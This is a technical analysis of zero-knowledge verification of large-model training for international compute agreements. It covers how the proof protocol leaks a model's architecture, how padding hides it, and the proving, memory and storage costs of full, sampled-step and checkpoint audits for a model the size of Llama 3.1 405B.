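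An inspector can use proving times to work out the ratio of a model's feed-forward width to its model width. Checking an entry takes about 90 constraints for each multiplication and addition used to compute it. Checking 4,605 entries of an attention query, which sum over the model width, therefore takes 6.8 billion constraints. Checking the same number of outputs from the last matrix of the feed-forward block, which sum over the feed-forward width, takes 22 billion. At the speed that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues assume for 1,024 GPUs, the two proofs would take about 7 and 22 seconds. Dividing the second time by the first, before rounding, gives 3.25, the exact ratio of the two widths, and the inspector doesn't need to know anything about the hardware. The feed-forward proof also has to cover the activation function, but the inspector can correct for this because the number of constraints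 for each type of check is public.

The number of zkVM segments, each about a million processor cycles long, could reveal the same ratio. The design merges the segment proofs into a single proof of about 200 kilobytes, and the developer should send only that proof. The developer should also either deliver answers at fixed times or pad every check to the size of the largest one.

**Hash paths.** As with the training data, the depth of a tensor's Merkle tree reveals its approximate size. For a text of 2,048 tokens, the output of a Llama 3.1 layer has 2²⁵ entries and the key tensor has 2²¹, so their trees have 25 and 21 levels. The four-level difference means the layer output is 16 times as wide as the key tensor, which suggests that 16 attention heads share each set of keys. The checker reads these paths privately, so the size leaks only if the developer opens a commitment outside the proof,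 such as in a dispute. Giving every tree 30 levels would prevent this leak. A path of that length takes about 1,500 constraints, a thousandth of the work for one entry of a matrix product.

When the inspector challenges a feed-forward block like the one in Llama 3.1, the developer commits to two additional tensors, the outputs of the block's two expanding matrices. A simpler block would need only one. If the inspector sees these commitments, they learn which type of block the model uses. The developer can hide this by always publishing the same number of commitments, adding dummy commitments where needed.

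The most revealing part of the design may be the device that monitors network traffic between machines, because in the stronger version the inspector owns it. Large training runs often divide each layer's weights among many machines, which send one another the missing parts as needed. One layer of Llama 3.1 has 3.19 billion parameters, or 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter. If the device shows 6.4 gigabytes arriving at a machine for each layer, the inspector can divide by two to get the number of parameters. When different layers run on different machines, the machines send layer outputs instead. By the paper's figures, the output for 2,048 tokens takes up 67 megabytes. Dividing the exact size, 67,108,864 bytes, by 2,048 tokens and by two bytes per value gives a width of 16,384.

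The formal analysis avoids this problem by assuming that the traffic is private and that the inspector receives only short tags made with a secret key. The inspector must not know the key, even though they own the device. To make this credible, both sides would have to examine the device and confirm that it outputs nothing else, not even traffic statistics. The device's count of exchanges, which is meant to expose undeclared steps, also depends on the number of layers and on how the developer divides the model. The device should therefore compare the numbers itself and report only whether they match.

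The published hash of the specification has no separate blinding value, so an inspector could use it to test a guess at the architecture if they also guessed the technical settings and the random seeds. This is infeasible if the seeds are long and unpredictable, but developers often choose simple ones such as 42. Adding a random 256-bit number to the specification would prevent this guessing.

The main text describes one public checker for all models, but in the formal analysis the zkVM program is compiled from the specification and kept private. If each architecture had its own program, the program identifier that an inspector normally receives with a zkVM proof would be a fingerprint of the architecture. The protocol should keep the single checker and have it read the compiled program as private data.

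The claim by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues is therefore too optimistic for the protocol as they describe it, but none of the leaks seems fundamental. If the protocol hid the compute counter and published one hash per training step, the inspector would learn the approximate scale but not necessarily the number of layers.

### Checking a hidden architecture against a rule

An inspector can enforce rules about an architecture without seeing it. The checker has the complete specification, so it can work out whether the model complies and output only the answer. This takes little computation because specifications are short. For example, to check that Llama 3.1 405B has fewer than a trillion parameters, the checker would multiply the dimensions of each of the 884 weight matrices, add the products to the sizes of the much smaller normalization vectors, and compare the total with the limit. It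 could check a limit on computation per token similarly. To show that the architecture stayed the same throughout a run, the developer only has to use the same specification hash in every proof.

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest similar checks on the training procedure (such as whether it included reinforcement learning) and on the data (such as whether a public classifier flags more than a certain share of it). Some rules concern the finished model, such as a maximum score on a dangerous-capability test. The developer can't prove compliance with these in advance, but could run a public evaluation program on the committed final weights and prove the result.

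These answers are useful only if the specification describes the model the developer trained. A developer might declare a smaller model to stay below a limit. If the real matrices are wider than declared, their entries are in different places in the Merkle tree, and the first check on the weights fails. If the real model has more layers than declared, the declared last layer doesn't produce the activations that the output matrix received, and the gradients there are wrong too, so a check at that point would expose the difference.

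Where possible, rules should refer to quantities, such as operation counts, rather than names of block types, because developers can often build the same thing from different parts. Suppose an agreement bans mixture-of-experts models, and the checker searches the specification for mixture-of-experts blocks. A developer could describe the experts as ordinary feed-forward blocks and multiply the outputs of the unused ones by zero. The checker would find no forbidden block, but it would count the unused experts' operations too. A model like Kimi K2 would then appear to need about 30 times as much computation per token and might exceed the compute limit.

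## What padding and hiding cost at frontier scale

Padding and architecture privacy both add computation to a proof, and the amount depends on how much computation the proof needs without them. Nobody has measured that baseline for training a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B. The available measurements come from smaller models, and some of the best-known are for inference, which has no backward pass or weight update.

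### Proving costs before padding

| System | What the developer proves | Model and conditions | Proving speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | One training iteration | VGG-11, 10 million parameters, 16 images | 882 s |
| VeriLoRA | One fine-tuning step | 3 to 13 billion parameters, one 80 GB A100 | 122 to 249 s |
| zkLLMPoT | Loss of a finished model on 512 tokens | 13 billion parameters, one 40 GB A100 | 131 s, main operations only |
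| DeepProve | Inference, a complete generated text | Gemma 3, 270 million parameters, CPU server | 86 tokens per minute |
| Attestable | Inference | Gemma 4 31B, one H100 | 53 tokens per second, according to the company |

Only the first two rows cover training. The Kaizen figure comes from Liang and colleagues, who also list 218 seconds for commitments. It's hard to tell from a network's size how long such a proof takes. According to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines*, zkDL needs less than a second per update for an 8-layer network that also has 10 million parameters, with a batch size of 64. But zkDL runs on a GPU and, unlike Kaizen, doesn't fold each proof into the next.

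An auditor who may see the data can avoid most of this overhead by repeating the training. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024) reports 6 seconds per iteration for the VGG-11 task and calls this 220 times as efficient as Kaizen. That ratio matches Kaizen's earlier figure of 22 minutes; with the 882-second figure, it would be about 150. Privacy therefore multiplies the time per iteration by roughly 150 for this small network.

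Xia and colleagues put VeriLoRA's proving time at about a thousand times that of the plain fine-tuning step. Pre-training would be harder to prove because every weight changes at every step. In low-rank fine-tuning, the base model stays fixed, so the developer can commit to it once and reuse the commitment.

Liang and colleagues estimated the proving time for the 13-billion-parameter model without timing a complete proof. They timed the main operations separately on made-up data with the right dimensions, estimated some times from measurements at other sizes, and added up the results. They had the GPU to themselves, and the same job took up to 70 times as long when other users shared it.

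For inference, *DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) reports 174 tokens per minute for GPT-2 and 86 for Gemma 3, and up to 1,855 when several machines share the work. Attestable's claimed rate is 37 times DeepProve's rate on Gemma 3, for a model more than 100 times as large. This is weak evidence of progress, because the hardware is different and, as noze points out, outsiders can't rerun Attestable's benchmark.

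### Proving every step

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite an estimate by Baker and colleagues that proving a training run would take about 5 × 10⁵ times as much computation as the training itself. Assuming Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, the training run would take about 26 million GPU-hours, or 67 days on 16,384 chips. At the estimated overhead, proving it on the same chips would take about 92,000 years.

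Padding the model and the number of steps to powers of two multiplies the training operations by 1.36, which raises the total from 92,000 years to 125,000. Nobody would choose this design even without padding, and a factor of 1.36, or even 10, doesn't affect that decision, because its designers would have to cut the proof's compute by a factor of 5 million to bring it down to a tenth of the training compute.

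The conclusion doesn't depend on the exact estimate. At VeriLoRA's ratio of about a thousand, the proof would take 184 years without padding and 250 with it. Even the commitments could take too much compute. Liang and colleagues need 124 to 142 seconds on an A100 to commit to each billion weights, or 14 to 16 hours for Llama 3.1 405B. Repeating this at each of 930,000 steps would take 13 to 15 million GPU-hours, about half as many as the training took.

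### Auditing a sample of steps

In the design by Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, the developer proves only the steps and matrix entries that the inspector draws. They budget 2.6 × 10¹³ constraints for one complete step. If 1,024 GPUs together prove 10⁹ constraints per second, the step takes 7.2 hours, or 7,400 GPU-hours. At their assumed price of $2 per GPU-hour, proving an audited step costs about $15,000.

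Auditing one step takes only 0.03 per cent as much compute as the whole run, but about 260 times the 28 GPU-hours that the step took in training. Auditing all 930,000 steps would take 6.9 billion GPU-hours, or 48 years on 16,384 chips. The design is practical only because the inspector leaves nearly all the steps unproved.

If 1 per cent of training steps are false, drawing 300 steps gives a 95 per cent chance of finding a false one. Proving those 300 steps completely takes 2.2 million GPU-hours, or 8 per cent of the run's total. With 1,024 GPUs, the developer would need three months for the proofs, longer than the training took.

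Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose a cheaper mix for a run of 100,000 steps:

- 10,000 checks of a single operation, at $12 each
- 500 checks of one layer's forward or backward pass, at $60 each
- 100 checks of six consecutive layers, at $360 each
- 10 checks of a complete step, at $14,000 each

The total is $326,000, or 0.33 per cent of a $100 million training budget. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would buy 0.6 per cent of the GPU-hours assumed here. This share is higher because the budget covers more than chip time.

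This mix covers many steps but checks very little of each. A training step of Llama 3.1 has about 2,600 matrix products in its blocks, counting the backward pass. If 1 per cent of the steps had one false product each, 10,000 random checks of single products would have less than a 4 per cent chance of finding any of them. The mix works much better against a developer who has to falsify most of a step to gain anything.

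Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think $15,000 to $25,000 would be enough for a compute limit alone, because a few checks expose an understated model or undeclared data.

All these estimates are for 2,048 tokens, which is one microbatch, the part of a batch that a machine processes at a time. A batch of 2²⁴ tokens contains 8,192 microbatches. Most of the sampled sums have the same length whatever the batch size, but the sums that give the weight gradients run over every token. If the proof had to recompute those sums for the whole batch, an audited step would take about 230 times as much work. The developer could instead prove the gradient for one random microbatch and show separately that the contributions add up, but the estimates don't include that second proof.

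### Evaluating the finished checkpoint

A proof about the finished model avoids the number of steps altogether. Liang and colleagues found that proving time rose only from 15.7 to 130.6 seconds as models grew from 125 million to 13 billion parameters. Their measurements stop there, so the cost for Llama 3.1 405B depends on how one extends them:

- If the trend continues, a 512-token text takes about 10 minutes on one A100.
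- Most of the proving time for their smaller models goes into softmax, the step that turns attention scores into weights. Its cost grows with the number of heads and layers. Llama 3.1 has 126 layers of 128 heads, compared with 40 layers of 40 heads in a typical model with 13 billion parameters. This gives about 22 minutes.
- If the cost grows in proportion to the parameters, the proof takes 68 minutes.

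Committing to the weights, which the developer does only once per checkpoint, takes another 14 to 16 hours. The total is at most 17 GPU-hours, less than a millionth of the training run. This estimate could easily be off by several times, because it extrapolates the measurements to a model 31 times as large and omits operations that Liang and colleagues did not measure. But it would have to be more than 10,000 times too low for the proof to take 1 per cent of the run's GPU-hours.

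An inspector would want more than one text. Proving a thousand texts of this length would take between 170 and 1,130 GPU-hours, which is still less than one audited training step takes.

Padding adds little here because the prover already extends its tables to powers of two and, as Liang and colleagues note, can skip the padded zeros when it computes the commitment. If the developer includes the zeros so that the timing doesn't reveal the model's size, committing to the padded model takes 17 to 19 hours. Hiding the architecture would require a different proof system. The 30 per cent overhead that Guo and colleagues measured for an image classifier would be negligible at this scale if it also applied to language models.

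### Padding the sampled steps

In the sampled-step design, padding adds less work to the proof than you might expect from the added parameters, because widening the model lengthens the sum that produces each sampled entry while the number of sampled entries stays at 4,605.

For one of the expanding feed-forward matrices in Llama 3.1, each entry in the forward pass is a sum over the 16,384 inputs. In the backward pass, each entry of the input gradient is a sum over the 53,248 outputs, and each entry of the weight gradient is a sum over the 2,048 tokens. The three sums have 71,680 terms in total. Padding the feed-forward width to 65,536 raises this total by 17 per cent, to 83,968, while the matrix grows by 23 per cent.

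Across the seven matrices in a layer, the total rises 11 per cent, from 323,584 terms to 360,448. The attention step takes the same compute as before, while the compute for the activation function grows in proportion to the feed-forward width. With two dummy layers to bring the depth from 126 to 128, an audited step takes 12 per cent more compute, or about 8,300 GPU-hours.

The table shows what other changes would do, using the same budget:

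| Change | Parameters | Cost of an audited step |
|---|---|---|
| Pad every dimension to a power of two | × 1.21 | × 1.12 |
| Double every width and the depth | × 8 | × 3.5 |
| Double every width, the depth and the size of each attention head | × 8 | × 3.9 |
| Use texts of 8,192 tokens instead of 2,048 | × 1 | × 1.8 |

A developer could therefore hide Llama 3.1 405B in a size class for models of about 3.2 trillion parameters by doing three and a half to four times as much proving work. This would raise the price of the mixed set of checks from $326,000 to about $800,000, still under 1 per cent of the training budget. For 300 complete steps, it would raise the proving work from 8 to about 29 per cent of the run, which a developer might well refuse.

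Longer texts make each check of the attention output more work, because the checker has to go through every token in the text to check a single entry. If Llama 3.1 trained on texts of 8,192 tokens, an audited step takes 1.8 times the published budget, even before any padding.

These figures assume that the inspector chooses entries privately, using the real dimensions. If the inspector drew from the padded tensors instead, many draws would land on zeros. For example, if every width were doubled, half the entries in a layer's output would be padding, and the inspector would need twice as many draws for the same chance of finding an error.

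Dummy steps have the same effect. When the developer pads 930,000 steps to 2²⁰, the inspector needs 338 draws instead of 300. Together with the larger cost per step, this raises the total to 2.8 million GPU-hours. The three designs then compare as follows:

| Design | GPU-hours without padding | GPU-hours with powers of two | Compared with the training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof of every step, at the estimate by Baker and colleagues | 13 trillion | 18 trillion | 500,000 to 680,000 times as much |
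| 300 complete steps drawn at random | 2.2 million | 2.8 million | 8 to 11 per cent |
| Loss of the finished model on one 512-token text | 14 to 17 | 17 to 20 | Less than a millionth |

The uncertainty in how much compute proving takes is larger than the effect of padding to powers of two. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give a range of 50 to 150 constraints for each multiplication and addition, so proving an unpadded step would take between about 4,100 and 12,300 GPU-hours. The strictness of the check matters even more. With 4,605 samples, an inspector can reliably detect errors that affect at least 1 per cent of a tensor's entries. Detecting errors in 0.1 per cent of the entries with the same reliability takes 46,052 samples and ten times as much computation for the matrix checks.

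### Work during training

The sampled-step design also slows down the training run. To answer a challenge, the developer must repeat a step and get exactly the same numbers, but GPUs normally add numbers in an order that varies from run to run, which can change the result. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues fixed the order for a 7-billion-parameter model on eight H100s. Training slowed by 1.6 per cent with texts of 2,048 tokens and by 8.2 per cent with texts of 8,192. For Llama 3.1 405B, an 8.2 per cent slowdown would add 2.2 million GPU-hours, as much as proving 300 complete steps would take.

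Hashing adds to this overhead. For each microbatch of 2,048 tokens, the developer commits to six tensors in every layer, which total 35 gigabytes across all layers. At 80 to 120 gigabytes per second, hashing them takes 300 to 450 milliseconds, which fits within a step of about one second. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that their current program slows training by 1.6 to 3.3 per cent, and they expect an optimized one to reach 0.5 to 1.5 per cent.

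Padding to powers of two barely affects the hashing. The six tensors in Llama 3.1 already have widths that are powers of two, so the developer only has to add two layers, which is 1.6 per cent more data. Doubling all the widths and the depth would increase the data to 140 gigabytes. Hashing it would take 1.2 to 1.8 seconds and no longer fit within the step.

The developer can avoid most of this extra work because the padding is known in advance. A Merkle tree over a block of zeros always has the same root, so the developer can compute that root once and insert it wherever the block occurs. A dummy layer's output is identical to its input, so the developer can reuse the input's hash too. An inspector who saw the individual hashes would notice the repeats, so the developer should publish only one blinded hash per step.

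Running the padded model on the GPUs would take much more compute. The extra parameters alone would add about 21 per cent, or 5.4 million GPU-hours, which is enough to prove more than 700 complete steps. Adding a zero doesn't change a sum, even in floating-point arithmetic, so the developer can train the model at its real size and put the zeros only in the proof, as long as the proof adds the original numbers in the same order as the GPU.

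The drawback is that the pace at which the hashes appear still depends on the real model.

A working system suggests that the estimates for the extra work during training may be too low. In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record a fingerprint of the weights, optimizer state and data at every update, and replay a random selection of updates. This made training a 2-billion-parameter model up to 19 per cent slower and used up to 11 per cent more memory. That overhead includes the replays, so it isn't directly comparable with the hashing estimate. Their method also doesn't prove the arithmetic in zero knowledge. At the scale of Llama 3.1 405B, a 19 per cent slowdown would add 5 million GPU-hours.

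### Memory and storage

Prover memory can rule out a padded size class even when the proving time is acceptable. Xia and colleagues report that VeriLoRA allocates a total of 2.9 terabytes to prove one fine-tuning step of a 7-billion-parameter model. This fits on an 80-gigabyte GPU only because the prover handles the layers one at a time. For a 13-billion-parameter model, the prover needed more than 40 gigabytes but ran within 80.

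Padding the depth therefore lengthens such a proof without raising its peak memory, while padding the width increases both. A layer of Llama 3.1 405B is about three times as wide as a layer of a 13-billion-parameter model and has about ten times as many weights. If memory grows by a factor between three and ten, one layer would need roughly 130 to 800 gigabytes, or two to ten such GPUs. Doubling the widths would double the memory for activations and quadruple the memory for weights.

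Xia and colleagues also found that in low-rank fine-tuning, the overhead of opening the commitments to the fixed weights stays nearly constant for inputs of 64 to 2,048 tokens. Padding a short text to a standard length therefore adds less overhead than the increase in length suggests, because only the rest of the proof grows. noze notes that Attestable has not published the memory requirement of its inference prover, so outsiders can't tell how much room it leaves for padding.

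The sampled-step design largely avoids the memory problem because its prover splits the work into segments of fixed size, but it needs a lot of storage. The 81 terabytes that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues budget for weights cover only the last 100 steps. To let the inspector challenge any of the 930,000 steps, the developer would have to keep about 750 petabytes of weights or recreate them from checkpoints.

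With a checkpoint every 100 steps, the weights would take up 7.5 petabytes, plus space for the optimizer's state. The developer would then have to repeat about 50 steps on average before answering a challenge. This takes 1,400 GPU-hours and adds about a fifth to the GPU-hours needed to prove a complete step. Padding doesn't increase the storage or the repeated work, because the developer can store and repeat the run at its real size.

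### Could approximate sumcheck lower the cost?

The sampled-step design takes a lot of computation because it checks matrix entries one multiplication at a time. Sumcheck can test an entire matrix product at a random point, but it relies on exact arithmetic, in which the order of additions doesn't matter. Floating-point arithmetic rounds each sum, so the order can change the result. If a computer keeps three digits, adding 0.004 to 1.00 twice gives 1.00, but adding the two 0.004s together first and then adding 1.00 gives 1.01. An ordinary sumcheck would therefore reject honest results.

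Without sampling, the checker would have to verify every multiplication. For one microbatch of Llama 3.1 405B, this would take about 2.2 × 10¹⁷ constraints and seven years on 1,024 GPUs. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues report 5.5 × 10¹⁸ constraints, but their own figure of 90 constraints per multiplication and addition gives the lower number.

In 2025, Bitan and colleagues proposed a version of sumcheck that tolerates small errors. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues think such a method could cut the largest part of their proving work by a factor of 10 to 100. An audited step would then take roughly 74 to 740 GPU-hours, and 300 audited steps would use less than 1 per cent of the run's compute. For this to work, they say, the commitments would have to stay secure with approximate values, and the checker would need an error limit tight enough to distinguish rounding from cheating.

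In *Delegating Computation with Approximate Arithmetic*, Das, Gupta and colleagues (2026) extend the idea from single sums to complete layered circuits. This is difficult because each check has to accept small errors, and a dishonest prover could use that allowance at every layer to make a large error disappear. They set the error limits backwards from the input so that a large error in the output stays detectable at every layer. The honest prover's work grows only slightly faster than the size of the circuit.

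This is a theoretical result without timings, and it does not yet offer a cheaper proof of training, for three reasons:

- **Precision:** The number of bits that Das and colleagues can show to be sufficient grows with the depth of the circuit times the logarithm of its size. For 100 layers and 2⁵¹ operations, roughly the number of multiplications in a microbatch, that product is already 5,100. The common GPU format FP32 has 24 bits of precision. The theoretical bound may be pessimistic, but the gap is very large.
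- **The claim:** The proof shows that a result is close to the exact answer. It does not show that the GPU produced these particular numbers, which is what the sampled-step design checks.
- **Proof length:** In the zero-knowledge version, communication grows almost in proportion to the length of the witness. The weights of Llama 3.1 405B alone take up 810 gigabytes, so the inspector could receive an enormous proof and estimate the model's size from its length.

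With approximate sumcheck, the prover would have to process complete matrices, so its work would grow roughly with the number of weights instead of the length of the sampled sums. Padding that doubles every width and the depth would then multiply the work by up to eight instead of three and a half. But the unpadded step would take only 740 GPU-hours, so the padded step would take about 5,900, compared with 26,000 in the current design.

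### Training that the estimates leave out

The budget for sampled steps covers only the pre-training of dense models. It also assumes a proof of the backward pass in native floating-point arithmetic, which Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues have not seen anyone produce for a complete language model.

Mixture-of-experts models need extra checks because a router selects the experts for each token during training. The developer would have to commit to these selections and prove that the selected experts had the highest scores. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues expect the computation needed for the proof to scale with the number of experts active for each token, not the total number. Kimi K2 uses eight experts per token. Hiding that number in a class that allows up to 16 would double the feed-forward part of the proof.

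Reinforcement learning adds more to prove, because the model generates its own training text. The developer would have to prove that the committed model produced this text with the declared random seed, and that the rewards were correct. If another model assigns the rewards, its training needs a proof too. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest starting with mathematics and programming tasks, where a fixed rule can check the answers, but they do not estimate the overhead of any of these proofs.

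Hardware errors could also make audits more expensive. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite rates of one undetected error per 10,000 to 100,000 GPU-hours, which would mean between 260 and 2,600 errors in a run of 26 million GPU-hours. If the inspector challenges an affected step, an honest developer who repeats it will get results that don't match the published hashes. At the higher rate, a sample of 300 would include about one affected step on average, assuming each error falls in a different step. The agreement would need a procedure for these mismatches, and any follow-up checks would also have to use the padded sizes.
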